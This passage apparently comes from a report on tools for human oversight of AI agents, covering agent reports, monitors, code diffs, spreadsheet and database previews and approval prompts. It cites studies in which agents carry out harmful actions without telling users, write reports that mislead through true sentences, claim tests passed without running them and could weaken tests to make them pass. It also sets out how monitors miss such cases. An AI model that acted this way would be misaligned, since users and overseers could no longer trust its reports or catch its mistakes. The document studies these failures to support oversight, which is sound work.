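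Agents can also leave harm to other people out of their accounts. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary requests that would hurt someone if carried out, such as booking a hot tub for a pregnant client whose record advised against hot water. The table shows how often three versions of a DeepSeek agent carried out these requests.

| Agent | Did it without telling the user | Did it and told the user |
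| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, thinking off | 76.7% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, thinking on | 50.3% | 1.6% |
| The 1017 build, thinking on | 14.5% | 0.7% |

Even the most careful of the three told the user in only about one in twenty of its harmful runs. Every task contained a harm, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI carried out the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs.

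### When every sentence is true

A report can mislead without a single false claim. Suppose the agent in the folder task had written these five sentences:

| Sentence | Supporting actions | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I compared the two photo folders and found the same file names in both." | 2 | It opened none of the pictures |
| "I deleted 'Site photos (2)'." | 5 | The deleted pictures may differ from the others |
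| "I entered the September invoices in the budget." | 8 and 9 | Nothing important |
| "I sent the summary to all nine addresses in 'Team contacts'." | 10 and 12 | The file is a year old, and two addresses are outside the company |
| "Every action completed successfully." | All twelve | No action checked whether the folders were duplicates or the recipients were right |

The agent no longer calls the folder a duplicate, but the reader will still conclude that it is one from the first two sentences. The last sentence then sounds as if the agent checked its work, although it means only that no tool returned an error.

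Sun and colleagues describe a similar case. Codex reported that all four checks of a connection to an outside service had passed. They had, but the software had reused a stored response and never contacted the service, so the connection remained untested.

### Tying a warning to evidence

A second model can look for decisions that the first did not point out. Sun and colleagues built three tests for such monitors, each with 100 examples from software engineering.

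| Test | What the researchers did | What the monitor has to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpecGAP | Removed about five requirements from a task document and left the code unchanged | Important behaviour that the document no longer covers |
| SilentSwap | Changed five documented behaviours in the code in ways the existing tests did not catch | What changed and where |
| FeedbackTrace | Cut off a real session just before the user objected to a decision | The decision that led to the objection |

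For example, a program that should count only exact matches might also count answers with a similar meaning. The program still runs and its tests pass, but its scores no longer mean the same thing.

Sun and colleagues organise the record before the monitor reads it. In FeedbackTrace, ordinary software gives an identifier to each paragraph the agent wrote and to each tool call with its result. It then groups these pieces by what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it replied, and sorts the groups by task. The monitor writes a warning that gives the decision, its likely effect and the choice the user should make, and cites one or two identifiers. The software rejects any identifier that is not in the record. In the two tests based on code, the monitor must cite lines it has read.

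The software can therefore prevent invented citations but not irrelevant ones. A warning can also cite the agent's narration, which proves that the agent wrote it but not that it is true.

In FeedbackTrace, the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence more often with the organised record for all eight models. The share of examples in which it did so ranged from 34% to 55% without the organised record and from 37% to 61% with it. A separate experiment added sessions that needed no warning, which made up half of its 100 sessions. The sensitivities (d′) in the last column are calculated from the published rates.

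| Monitor | Needed warnings given: raw, organised | False alarms: raw, organised | d′: raw, organised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90%, 94% | 88%, 84% | 0.1, 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 50%, 58% | 40%, 30% | 0.3, 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 46%, 54% | 36%, 16% | 0.3, 1.1 |

Luna also warned about most of the harmless sessions, so its results are less impressive than they first seem. GLM-5.3 did best with the organised record but still missed nearly half of the decisions that needed a warning. Better retrieval alone will not fix this, because these three monitors had the relevant events in view in every failure that Sun and colleagues examined from the main FeedbackTrace test.

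They also gave Codex five research tasks based on known problems, once with a review step that used this method and once without. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the review and in none without it. In one task, it found that 8 of 80 added training examples came from the data meant for testing, and it dropped the apparent improvement. This is encouraging, but Codex ran each task only once per condition.

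### Linking, listing and comparing

The simplest remedy is to link each claim in the final report to the log. A claim about an action needs a link to the tool call that carried it out, and a claim about an outcome needs a link to the action that checked it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* includes a session in which the agent wrote that all tests passed, although it had only searched the test files. Software could mark that claim "no test run found". It should also check the order of events, because a test run before the last edit does not cover the final code.

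Links would not have exposed the misleading report above, since every sentence in it has a supporting action. Links may not make people more accurate either, judging by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study.

A list of what the agent did not do addresses that gap more directly. Agents rarely volunteer one. Only 5.3% of the claims in the coding sessions concerned something the agent had not done. The list has to be selective, because an agent leaves countless things undone. It could include planned steps with no matching action, requirements with no evidence in the log that the agent met them, and skipped checks that would normally come before a risky action. For the photo folder, the entry would be "No pictures opened before deletion".

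If the model lists what it did not do, it may leave out checks it never considered. Software can make the list by comparing the plan with the log, but agents drop so many steps for good reasons that the list could be long. Claims about inaction are also hard to verify. "I did not change the settings file" looks true if no tool call names the file, but a script that the agent ran may have changed it.

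Separate software can also compare the whole report with the log. In the coding sessions, fixed rules settled 45% of the claims, such as those that named a file or command, and a language model judged most of the rest. The researchers checked 99 of the model's judgements by hand. The model had accepted 67% of those claims, but the human reader accepted only 36%. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from their estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support. A product with a similar checker would mark many claims as supported when the log does not support them.

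Kumar and colleagues watch for signs of trouble during the run instead of using the agent's report. These signs include repeated actions, unusual screens and phrases like "going in circles". At one setting, their alarm caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and went off in 6.6% of successful runs. It caught none of the failures in document or media-player tasks, which tended to be quick and uneventful. Deleting the photos would probably look just as uneventful.

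None of these four papers tested whether the remedies help people notice unwanted actions. However, the harness could add its own line to the final report for each deletion and each message to an outside address, so that the report does not depend on the model's account of those actions.

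## Reviewing code changes as diffs

When a coding agent's final report is unreliable, the developer can still look at the code, usually by reading a line-by-line diff of the changed files. Ordinary software computes the diff from the saved files, so errors in the agent's report can't affect it.

The files normally belong to a repository, a project folder whose history is recorded by a version-control system such as Git. A Git diff shows how two saved states differ, but not the steps between them. If an agent rewrites a function five times and ends with the original text, the diff is empty.

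### How software computes a line diff

Suppose an agent reorganises a six-line script that enters invoices in a budget.

| Line | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `check_dates(invoices)` | `open_sheet(budget)` |
| 2 | `check_totals(invoices)` | `enter_amounts(invoices)` |
| 3 | `open_sheet(budget)` | `save_sheet(budget)` |
| 4 | `enter_amounts(invoices)` | `check_dates(invoices)` |
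| 5 | `save_sheet(budget)` | `check_totals(invoices)` |
| 6 | `email(team)` | `email(team)` |

A diff program looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of lines that both versions contain in the same order, with or without other lines in between. Here it has four lines: the three that handle the sheet and the one that sends the email. The program treats every other line in the old version as a deletion and every other line in the new version as an insertion. Together they form the shortest edit script, the smallest set of deletions and insertions that turns the old file into the new one. If the versions have n and m lines and share a subsequence of c lines, the script has

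n + m − 2c = 6 + 6 − 8 = 4 edits.

The diff marks deletions with a minus sign and insertions with a plus sign:

```
- check_dates(invoices)
- check_totals(invoices)
  open_sheet(budget)
  enter_amounts(invoices)
  save_sheet(budget)
+ check_dates(invoices)
+ check_totals(invoices)
  email(team)
```

*An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (Myers, 1986) turns the search for this script into a search for the shortest path across a grid. Schindelin (2009) describes the grid in the source code of JGit, a Java version of Git. The old lines are the columns, the new lines are the rows, and the path runs from the upper left corner to the lower right. A step to the right deletes an old line and a step down inserts a new one. Where the two lines match, the path can move diagonally without adding to its length.

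The algorithm finds out how far it can get with no edits, then with one, then with two, until a path reaches the far corner. On each diagonal of the grid, it keeps only the path that has got furthest. The successful path in the example develops like this:

| Edits | Progress |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None, because the first lines differ |
| 1 | Deletes the date check |
| 2 | Deletes the totals check, then passes the three sheet lines for free |
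| 3 | Inserts the date check in its new place |
| 4 | Inserts the totals check, passes the email line for free and reaches the end |

The running time is at most proportional to N × D, where N is the total number of lines in both versions and D is the number of edits. The method is therefore fast when the versions are similar, as they usually are.

The diff is correct, but it does not mark the deleted and inserted lines as the same two checks. The script now saves the amounts before it checks them, so a wrong amount gets into the budget before a check can stop it. Even a reviewer who recognises the checks might think that the agent only tidied the code.

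The same change can also look different under another diff algorithm. Git's *diff-algorithm-option* manual page lists Myers's algorithm as the default, along with three others. *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (2025) reports that published descriptions of one of these, histogram, are inconsistent, so the paper's author had to work out the method from Git's code. Git also adjusts the boundaries of hunks, the groups of neighbouring changes in a diff, to make the output easier to read.

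### Lines, words and syntax

A line diff marks a whole line even if only one character has changed, while a word diff marks only the words that differ. A syntax-aware diff parses each version of the code into a tree of its parts, such as functions and conditions, and compares the trees.

| Change | Line diff | Word diff | Syntax-aware diff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One number in a long line | Marks the whole line | Marks the number | Marks the number |
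| Two checks moved down | Two deletions and two insertions | Deletions and insertions | Some tools show a move |
| One line split over three, with the same meaning | Marks all the lines involved | Marks little or nothing | Can ignore the new layout |

*A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (2024) notes that line diffs don't represent moves or updates, and that existing tree-based tools can produce edits that don't match what the programmer meant to do. *BDiff* (2025) describes a compromise that compares blocks of lines without parsing the code. Difftastic, a syntax-aware tool, supports more than 30 programming languages. For file types it does not recognise, it uses a line diff with the changed words highlighted.

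A syntax-aware diff would save reviewers from reading harmless reformatting, which matters when an agent edits many files. But it compares the code's structure, not its effects, so even if it marked the two checks as moved, it would not show that the script now saves unchecked amounts.

### Accepting a hunk, a file or the whole task

Some interfaces let the developer accept or reject each hunk. This gives the most control, but hunks can depend on one another. For example, moving two checks to a distant part of a long script produces one hunk that deletes them and another that inserts them. Accepting only the deletion would remove the checks, and accepting only the insertion would make the script run them twice.

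Accepting by file has the same problem if the agent renames a function in one file and updates the calls to it in another. Accepting the whole task keeps related changes together, but the developer has to accept unwanted changes with the wanted ones. A reasonable compromise is to reject a hunk by asking the agent to redo the work without it, and then to test the result, though this gives the developer a new diff to read.

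### What a diff leaves out

A diff shows how the text of certain files differs between two moments. It can show that an agent deleted a line from one of those files, but it leaves out several things the developer might need to know.

| Missing from the diff | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Commands the agent ran | It ran a script downloaded from the web and then removed the script |
| Effects outside the repository | It deleted customer records from a live database |
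| Files that Git ignores | It replaced a password in a local settings file |
| Unchanged code that now behaves differently | A function returns prices in cents instead of euros, and an old invoice program still expects euros |
| Changes the agent should have made | It added a way to create accounts but none to delete them |

Commands and outside effects belong in the action log. The last two rows are harder because the developer has to think of code that isn't on the screen. An interface can help with the invoice program by listing every place that uses the changed function. For a missing feature, the developer has to compare the diff with the request.

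### One line with large effects

Suppose an agent has to stop a server's disk from filling up. It writes 400 lines of code to compress old log files, and it also changes one line in a settings file:

```
- keep_backups_days: 365
+ keep_backups_days: 30
```

The server makes one backup a day, and a cleanup program deletes backups older than the limit. That night it deletes 335 of them. The diff does not show the cleanup program, because nobody changed it.

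All three kinds of diff show the new number accurately, and a word diff highlights it, but the reviewer still has to know which program reads the setting and what it will do on its next run. The tests probably pass too, because they are unlikely to use the real backups. Changing the number back the next morning would not restore the lost files.

The size of the diff is misleading here because the dangerous change is one line among about 400. A better display would add a consequence that the diff doesn't show, such as "the next cleanup will delete 335 backups". Software could generate this warning by running the cleanup program in a mode that lists files without deleting them, but someone would have to build that mode and connect it to the setting.

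### How developers review agents' code

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. They concluded that these developers did not practice "vibe coding", which means trusting an agent's code without careful review.

Nine of the 13 participants read the diffs, and all nine were working in their own field. Seven of them also ran the program or its tests. Three others were working on unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily review the code. They watched the agent's decisions and the program's output instead, and two of them refused to let the agent install extra packages. The last participant wrote the code himself. The pattern suggests that people read diffs when they can understand them, although 13 people are too few to be sure. The participants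 also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it ran, so reviewing its work afterwards was their main chance to catch mistakes.

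How thoroughly developers reviewed diffs depended on the project. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. A third started with an overview of the diff, then reviewed the most important parts and left small things until last. That order makes sense for most code, but it would also leave the backup setting until last.

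Reading the code was harder because the developers had not written it. One spent a long time on a change as small as a font size because he first had to understand the agent's code. The developers also felt they had to review everything again after a correction, since an agent that fixes one problem may change something else. A diff against the version they last reviewed would give them less to read, though unchanged code may still behave differently after the fix.

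Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that developers used to keep up:

- They treated the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of the changes.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject well enough to judge.

Coding agents abandon many of their planned steps, so reading the plan is a poor substitute for reading the diff. Even users who read the diff find it harder to avoid trusting the agent when the code is in an area they don't know well. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." He had read the diff, but he may not have known Go well enough to spot mistakes in it.

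The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because developers can insist on control and still skim the changes, especially when they think a task is simple. Neither study measured how many faults the developers missed. Participants also tended to give agents small tasks (a median of 1.8 steps per prompt in Huang and colleagues' observations), whereas agents now often work for much longer before anyone sees a diff.

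### More code for each reviewer

In most companies, a colleague also reviews the diff before the change goes into the main version of the code. The author submits the proposed change for review as a pull request.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this process at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code.

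| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Pull requests | 3.1 times as many |
| People who review | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | About twice as many |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 to 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% to 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% to 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% to 84% |

The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number tripled, so roughly nine times as many had no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. With twice the load and larger diffs, reviewers seem unlikely to have read each one as closely as before, though some may have read carefully and approved without commenting.

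The quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-labelled work with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss faults that nobody has found yet. The company had also begun to approve some pull requests automatically, so part of the fall in human review was deliberate and not due to tired reviewers.

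The decline does not seem specific to code that AI wrote. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations, the review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but that the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of code.

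In public projects, pull requests made with AI often get no visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of agents' pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the accepted pull requests that people had made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Some maintainers surely read the code without recording a review, so these figures are upper limits on the share of pull requests that went unread.

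### The order of the files

Most review tools list changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether file order affects which faults reviewers find. They asked 106 people, most of them developers, to review a change to five files, with one fault planted in the first file and another in the last. They swapped the positions of these two files for about half the participants.

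| Fault | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A condition that missed one case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing "break" command | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the missed case was statistically significant. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three-quarters said a fault's position had not affected whether they found it, so reviewers may not realise they need to compensate for position.

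The effect looks much smaller in project histories. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 pull requests. Among files that developers changed again in the next pull request, the share that were part of a bug fix rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth. This is a rough measure, because a bug fix can involve a file that was not at fault, and alphabetical order may put different kinds of code in different positions.

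The number of files had a clearer effect on comments. Each additional file in a change lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file in a 15-file change has about 60% lower odds of receiving a comment than a file in a 5-file change.

Alphabetical order is easy to improve on, but the best alternative isn't obvious. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) looks for other orders in reviewers' behaviour, including largest diff first, which would put the backup setting last. Listing risky files first would work better if the software recognised the setting as risky. Otherwise, marking the files the reviewer hasn't opened would at least show what is left to review.

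### Making diffs easier to check

The most common advice is to keep changes small, and the figures on comments support it. But Rahman and colleagues found that files from pull requests with two or three files were part of later bug fixes more than 60% of the time, compared with 35% for files from pull requests with ten. They suggest that a very small change may give reviewers too little context. Another possible explanation is that developers make many small changes to code that already has problems, so the finding is not a reason to aim for ten files. An agent should divide its work into pieces that each make sense alone, because splitting a task further would only give the reviewer more approvals to click through.

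Grouping changes by purpose could help with this. In the backup example, the reviewer would see the 400 lines on compression in one group and the new setting in another, and could ask whether anyone had wanted the setting. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 66% of reviewers asked for features such as grouping related files or choosing their own order. However, if a model does the grouping, it may put both changes under "free up disk space", an accurate label that would hide the fact that the agent had done two separate things.

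Explanations attached to hunks carry a similar risk. Dhanorkar and colleagues recommend adding the agent's intentions, reasoning and proposed tests to the diff, and a reason beside each hunk would spare developers from searching a long report. But a reason such as "shortened backup retention to save space" could make the reviewer more comfortable with a harmful change. A list of the programs that read the retention setting would be more useful, and ordinary software can often compile one.

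Tests run the new code together with unchanged code, which no arrangement of the diff can do. For example, a test that prints an invoice would probably fail if a change switched prices to cents. But a test covers only the behaviour its author thought of, and an agent that misunderstood the request may write tests with the same misunderstanding. One of the interviewed developers argued that people could ignore the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. That would require tests for everything that matters, including how many backups should remain the next morning.

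None of these studies compared how many faults people found with and without grouping, explanations or extra tests. Until someone does, changes to existing tests should go at the top of the diff, because an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening the test instead of fixing the code.

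## Previewing changes to documents, spreadsheets and databases

Programmers usually put one instruction on each line, so a line diff of code points to roughly the right place even when it doesn't explain the effect. Line diffs work less well for other material. In plain text, a paragraph is often one long line, so adding a comma marks the whole paragraph as changed. An Excel file is a compressed package, so by default Git shows only that the file has changed. A one-line database command can alter thousands of rows, and a diff of the project's files won't show those changes.

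As with the backup setting, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Deleting "not" from "The total does not include the site survey" reverses the meaning, but rewriting the whole sentence as "The site survey is not part of the total" preserves it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) give the similar example of a recipe, where changing 200 g of butter to 800 g ruins the dish but changing it to 0.2 kg is harmless. To score models' edits, they wrote a separate comparison program for each of 52 kinds of document. General measures of similarity, including a language model acting as judge, captured at most 25% of the variation in those programs' scores.

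### Tracked changes and suggestions

Tracked changes show inserted and deleted words inside the document, where the reader can accept or reject each edit. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) presents InkSync, a text editor that handles a model's suggestions this way. The model returns a list of edits rather than a revised document. Each edit contains the passage to replace, the new wording and a label for whether the edit adds information. InkSync discards an edit if the passage isn't in the document. Otherwise, it compares the old and new text word by word and shows the difference with buttons to accept or dismiss it.

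*FilingLoop* (2026), which tests agents on revising company filings, has a stricter rule that the passage must be at least five words long and occur exactly once. The agent receives a list of rejected edits with the reasons.

This format protects the rest of the document, because an agent that corrects one figure can't also reword another paragraph without producing a second visible edit, as it could if it rewrote the whole file. In tests by Laban, Schnabel and Neville, models carried out an instruction and then its reverse, such as splitting a ledger by category and merging it again, so a perfect model would have restored the original. After 20 such edits, the three best of 19 models, all since superseded, had lost an average of 25% of the content. The researchers also gave four of the models tools for editing files and running code, and these models did slightly worse with the tools than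 without them. The tasks reorganised whole documents, which is harder than correcting a figure. Nobody reviewed the edits, so the tests don't show how much damage people would have caught.

The damage built up gradually. After two edits, documents edited by the three best models still had 94% to 97% of their content. Someone who compares each version with the previous one has to spot a few small losses each time. Comparing the latest version with the original shows all the losses together, but they are mixed in with every edit the user wanted.

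### Warnings about new facts

InkSync warns the user when an edit introduces new information. The model judges only whether the information is new, which is easier than judging whether it is true. Its labels matched a manual check for 97.5% of 200 edits. The user can then open suggested web searches to check the claim. Later, an audit view highlights any remaining text written by the model, and a reviewer can mark each passage as verified, incorrect or unsure.

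To test these features, Laban, Vig and colleagues had 35 people adapt a travel company's emails to fictional customers. They instructed GPT-4 to put subtle errors in every other reply, so about half of its suggested edits were wrong. Participants kept out 43.5% of the wrong edits with the warnings and searches, and 23.4% without them. When someone also audited the finished email, the two stages together prevented or detected 73%.

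Even with the warnings, more than half of the wrong edits got into the emails, although errors were common enough to make people suspicious. The paper's introduction gives a 44% reduction in accepted errors, but the reported averages fell from 2.3 to 1.7 per email, about a quarter. The main results also leave out how many accurate edits people dismissed, so participants may have rejected more edits overall, whether right or wrong. The task without warnings seems to have always come first, so practice could also explain part of the gain.

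The features are also less useful for deletions. Deleting "not" might not count as new information, and a deleted caveat leaves nothing for the audit view to highlight, so someone auditing a document also needs the list of accepted deletions.

### One changed range in the budget

Suppose that in the folder task, the September column of the budget already has four amounts, totaling 8,200, in cells C2 to C5. Cells C6 to C11 are empty and reserved for the six invoices. The total is in C12, and another cell subtracts it from the limit of 12,000. At action 9, the agent enters all six amounts correctly but also changes the formula in C12 from `=SUM(C2:C11)` to `=SUM(C2:C10)`. This leaves out the last invoice, for 1,540.

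| Display | What it shows |
| --- | --- |
| Text diff of the exported values | Six new amounts, a total that rises from 8,200 to 10,860, and a remainder that falls from 3,800 to 1,140 |
| Cell-level comparison of results | The same numbers, highlighted in the spreadsheet |
| Cell-level comparison of formulas | C11 becomes C10 in the formula for the total |
| Map of dependencies | No link from the last invoice to the total |
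| Recalculation with the old formula | A total of 12,400, which is 400 over the limit |

The first two displays look reassuring because new invoices should raise the total. The formula comparison exposes the fault, but the user has to notice one changed cell reference. The recalculation shows that the project is over budget, while the agent is about to tell nine people that there is money left. Ordinary software can do this recalculation by entering the new amounts in a copy of the spreadsheet and keeping the old formulas.

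Comparing only results can also miss a change to a formula. If the agent changes the range while C11 is still empty, the total stays at 8,200. In a study of the spreadsheet assistant *TableTalk* (2025), one participant didn't realise that the assistant had changed a formula because the values in the column stayed the same. A cell-level comparison therefore has to cover both formulas and results.

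*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the eight people who tried an early prototype complained that highlighting changed cells left the calculations hidden. The researchers then built PISTA, an Excel agent that pauses when it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It shows each formula with the cells that the formula reads and writes.

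Sixteen people used PISTA and a plain agent on two financial tasks. With PISTA, they explained the agent's work more fully and found its changes easier to identify, but they met about the same share of the task's requirements (53% with PISTA, 50% with the plain agent). PISTA sessions averaged 2.12 detected issues, compared with 1.75 for the plain agent, but these counts include issues that the tool pointed out, and the paper reports no significant difference. Only six participants used the formula display. One participant said they trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough".

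A plan is even less likely to reveal the changed range. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested an Excel agent whose plans had at most seven one-sentence steps and left out technical details. The 24 participants preferred it to an agent without a plan, but the final workbooks did not differ notably between the two agents. In the budget example, such a plan might include the step "Add the invoices and update the total", which describes what the user wants without specifying the range. The agent also let users run part of the plan and then inspect the spreadsheet, which would be more useful here.

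### Reviewing data analysis step by step

To analyze data, an agent often writes a program that filters, groups and combines tables to produce an answer. *WaitGPT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) turned such programs into diagrams that grew as the model wrote the code. Each operation had its own box, and users could open the tables produced between operations or change a single step.

Twelve people judged whether each of the model's ten analyses was correct. Six of the analyses contained a fault. Each person used the diagram for some analyses and plain code for others, and each analysis was judged by six people with the diagram and six without it.

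| Fault | Correct judgements with code only | With the diagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorted numbers as text | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Missed a grouping condition | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Missed a filter | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Kept duplicates, first dataset | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Kept duplicates, second dataset | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Combined values wrongly | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Total | 21 of 36 | 24 of 36 |

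The diagram made a clear difference only for the first fault, where participants could easily open the table and look at the numbers. It didn't help with the missing filter because it showed only the steps the model had taken. The question asked for the ten current employees with the highest salaries, but the model didn't filter out people on leave. Ten of the 12 participants said the diagram made them more confident in the results, a large effect given that there were only three more correct judgements.

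*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar et al., 2024) compared two ways of dividing up an analysis with a chat version. One showed the model's assumptions about the data, then a plan for the whole task, then the code. The other went through one small goal at a time, showing assumptions, code and results for each. Users could edit the assumptions in both, but not in the chat version, which listed its assumptions and ran all the code at once.

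Eighteen experienced Python users completed two tasks with each version. Each task had two traps that the model had failed to handle in every trial run. For example, finding the top-rated Nivea products required searching for several sub-brands, but the model looked only for "Nivea". A list of five highly rated products looks right even if the best one is missing.

Participants knew they were responsible for finding mistakes, but they declared the work finished with a mistake remaining in 31 of 108 cases: 13 with chat, 10 with the version that planned the whole task and 8 with the step-by-step version. These differences were not statistically significant, although participants felt more in control and found checking easier with both new versions than with chat. One said they felt less need to check the result because they had inspected every step.

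Both studies used versions of GPT-4, but people's checking habits may have changed less than the models since then. In *Data Formulator 2* (2024), some people checked the simple early steps of an analysis and then assumed that the harder steps built on them were also right.

### Dry runs for databases

A dry run reports what a command would do before it takes permanent effect. Suppose the project's six September invoices are also in the company's accounting database, and the agent has to mark them as paid. It writes:

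```
UPDATE invoices SET status = 'paid'
WHERE month = 9
```

The command doesn't specify a year or project, so it would change every September invoice the company has ever received. To preview the changes, the harness can start a transaction, a group of database operations that becomes permanent only when the software commits it. The harness runs the command, records the old and new values, and cancels the transaction. The user then sees "3,214 invoices from eight years would change" and can refuse.

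A row count helps only if the user knows roughly what to expect. Even then, if the user expects six invoices and the agent picks six from the wrong project, the count will look right. The preview should therefore list the rows when there are few and group them when there are many, for instance by year, project or previous status. A line such as "12 disputed invoices would become paid" would be easier to notice than the first ten rows of a long table.

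A dry run can also be wrong. Other people may change the data between the preview and the real run, so the harness should check the affected rows again and stop if they differ. Keeping the transaction open while the user decides would avoid this but could block colleagues' work. The row count may leave out related records that the database deletes automatically. If the command triggers an email, cancelling the transaction won't recall it, so the harness should preview such commands on a copy of the database with outside connections switched off.

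None of these studies tested whether dry runs help people catch wrong commands. Sabouri and colleagues cite one related system, SQLucid, which let non-experts edit plain-language explanations of database queries and improved their accuracy. But an explanation of the command above might read "Mark the September invoices as paid", which sounds correct, so the user would need to see the number of rows to notice the mistake.

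### Text, meaning or consequences

Many users judge a change by its result. In *Vibe Coding for Visualization Implementation* (2026), participants rarely reviewed the code for their charts, and only three read the model's text. Most ran the program and judged the chart. Users can spot a misplaced label this way, but not a plausible chart of the wrong data. A result is easier to judge when users can compare it with something, such as the previous result or a limit. *VizLinter* (2021) describes a tool that shows the edited code beside the chart before and after the change.

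For spreadsheets and databases, the preview should probably show the consequences first, with the formula or command beside them. Prose has no formula to recalculate, so the user needs to see the exact words, preferably with changes to names, amounts, dates and negations first. A model could add a note on how the meaning has changed, but general measures of similarity have performed poorly, which is a reason to show even the edits the model considers harmless. None of these studies compared the three kinds of preview on the same faults.

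An error can also pass from one kind of material to another. *LEDGER* (2026), a paper on agents that edit linked documents, warns that errors may spread unnoticed from one document to the next. If the agent in the folder task copies the wrong remainder into its summary, tracked changes will show a new sentence that agrees with the spreadsheet. The budget preview would have to list that email among the things the changed total affects.

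## Approval prompts before single actions

A dry run protects the user only if the agent waits for an answer before acting. With an approval prompt, the harness holds back one tool call, shows it to the user and executes it only if the user agrees.

Approving a single action differs from approving a plan, because the agent often hasn't chosen the exact folder or recipients when the user approves the plan. It also differs from reviewing a diff, which shows a change the agent has already made. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that some effects of a coding agent's actions never appear in the code. If an agent sends a password to another server, for example, the diff may be empty, so an approval prompt could be the user's only chance to object.

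### How a prompt works

The user's settings determine which actions trigger a prompt. *Choose a permission mode*, part of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, describes several modes. In manual mode, the harness asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, but the agent can read files in its working folders freely. Another mode also lets the agent edit, move and copy files without asking. In auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The most permissive mode allows nearly everything, but by default it doesn't automatically approve commands it recognises as deleting critical folders.

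An approval prompt usually lets the user allow the action once, allow it and similar actions from then on, or refuse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes another option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can hand control back to a person to change the action's details before it runs. In the folder task, the user could then remove two addresses instead of refusing the whole email.

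If the user chooses not to see similar prompts again, the harness saves a rule. A narrow rule might allow one program that formats code. A rule that allows every Python command is much broader because a Python program can delete files or send data. Broad rules are common, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every command and another 43% whose rules were broad enough to have almost the same effect.

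### Two prompts for the same deletion

Both of these prompts could appear before action 5 in the folder task.

| Part | Poor prompt | Better prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Not shown | You asked: "Tidy the shared project folder" |
| Action | `delete_folder("Site photos (2)")` | Delete "Site photos (2)" from the shared project folder |
| Consequence | Not shown | 46 pictures disappear for the whole team; the drive keeps a copy for thirty days |
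| Evidence | Not shown | The file names match those in "Site photos"; the agent has not opened any pictures (see action 2) |
| Choices | Allow; allow and don't ask again; refuse | Keep the folder and continue; compare the pictures first; delete this folder |

The first four rows of the better prompt follow design principles from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends repeating the user's own words, showing the exact action that the harness will execute, stating the combined effect of that action and earlier steps, and linking each claim to evidence. Missing evidence should be marked as missing. The last row lets the user object without writing a new instruction.

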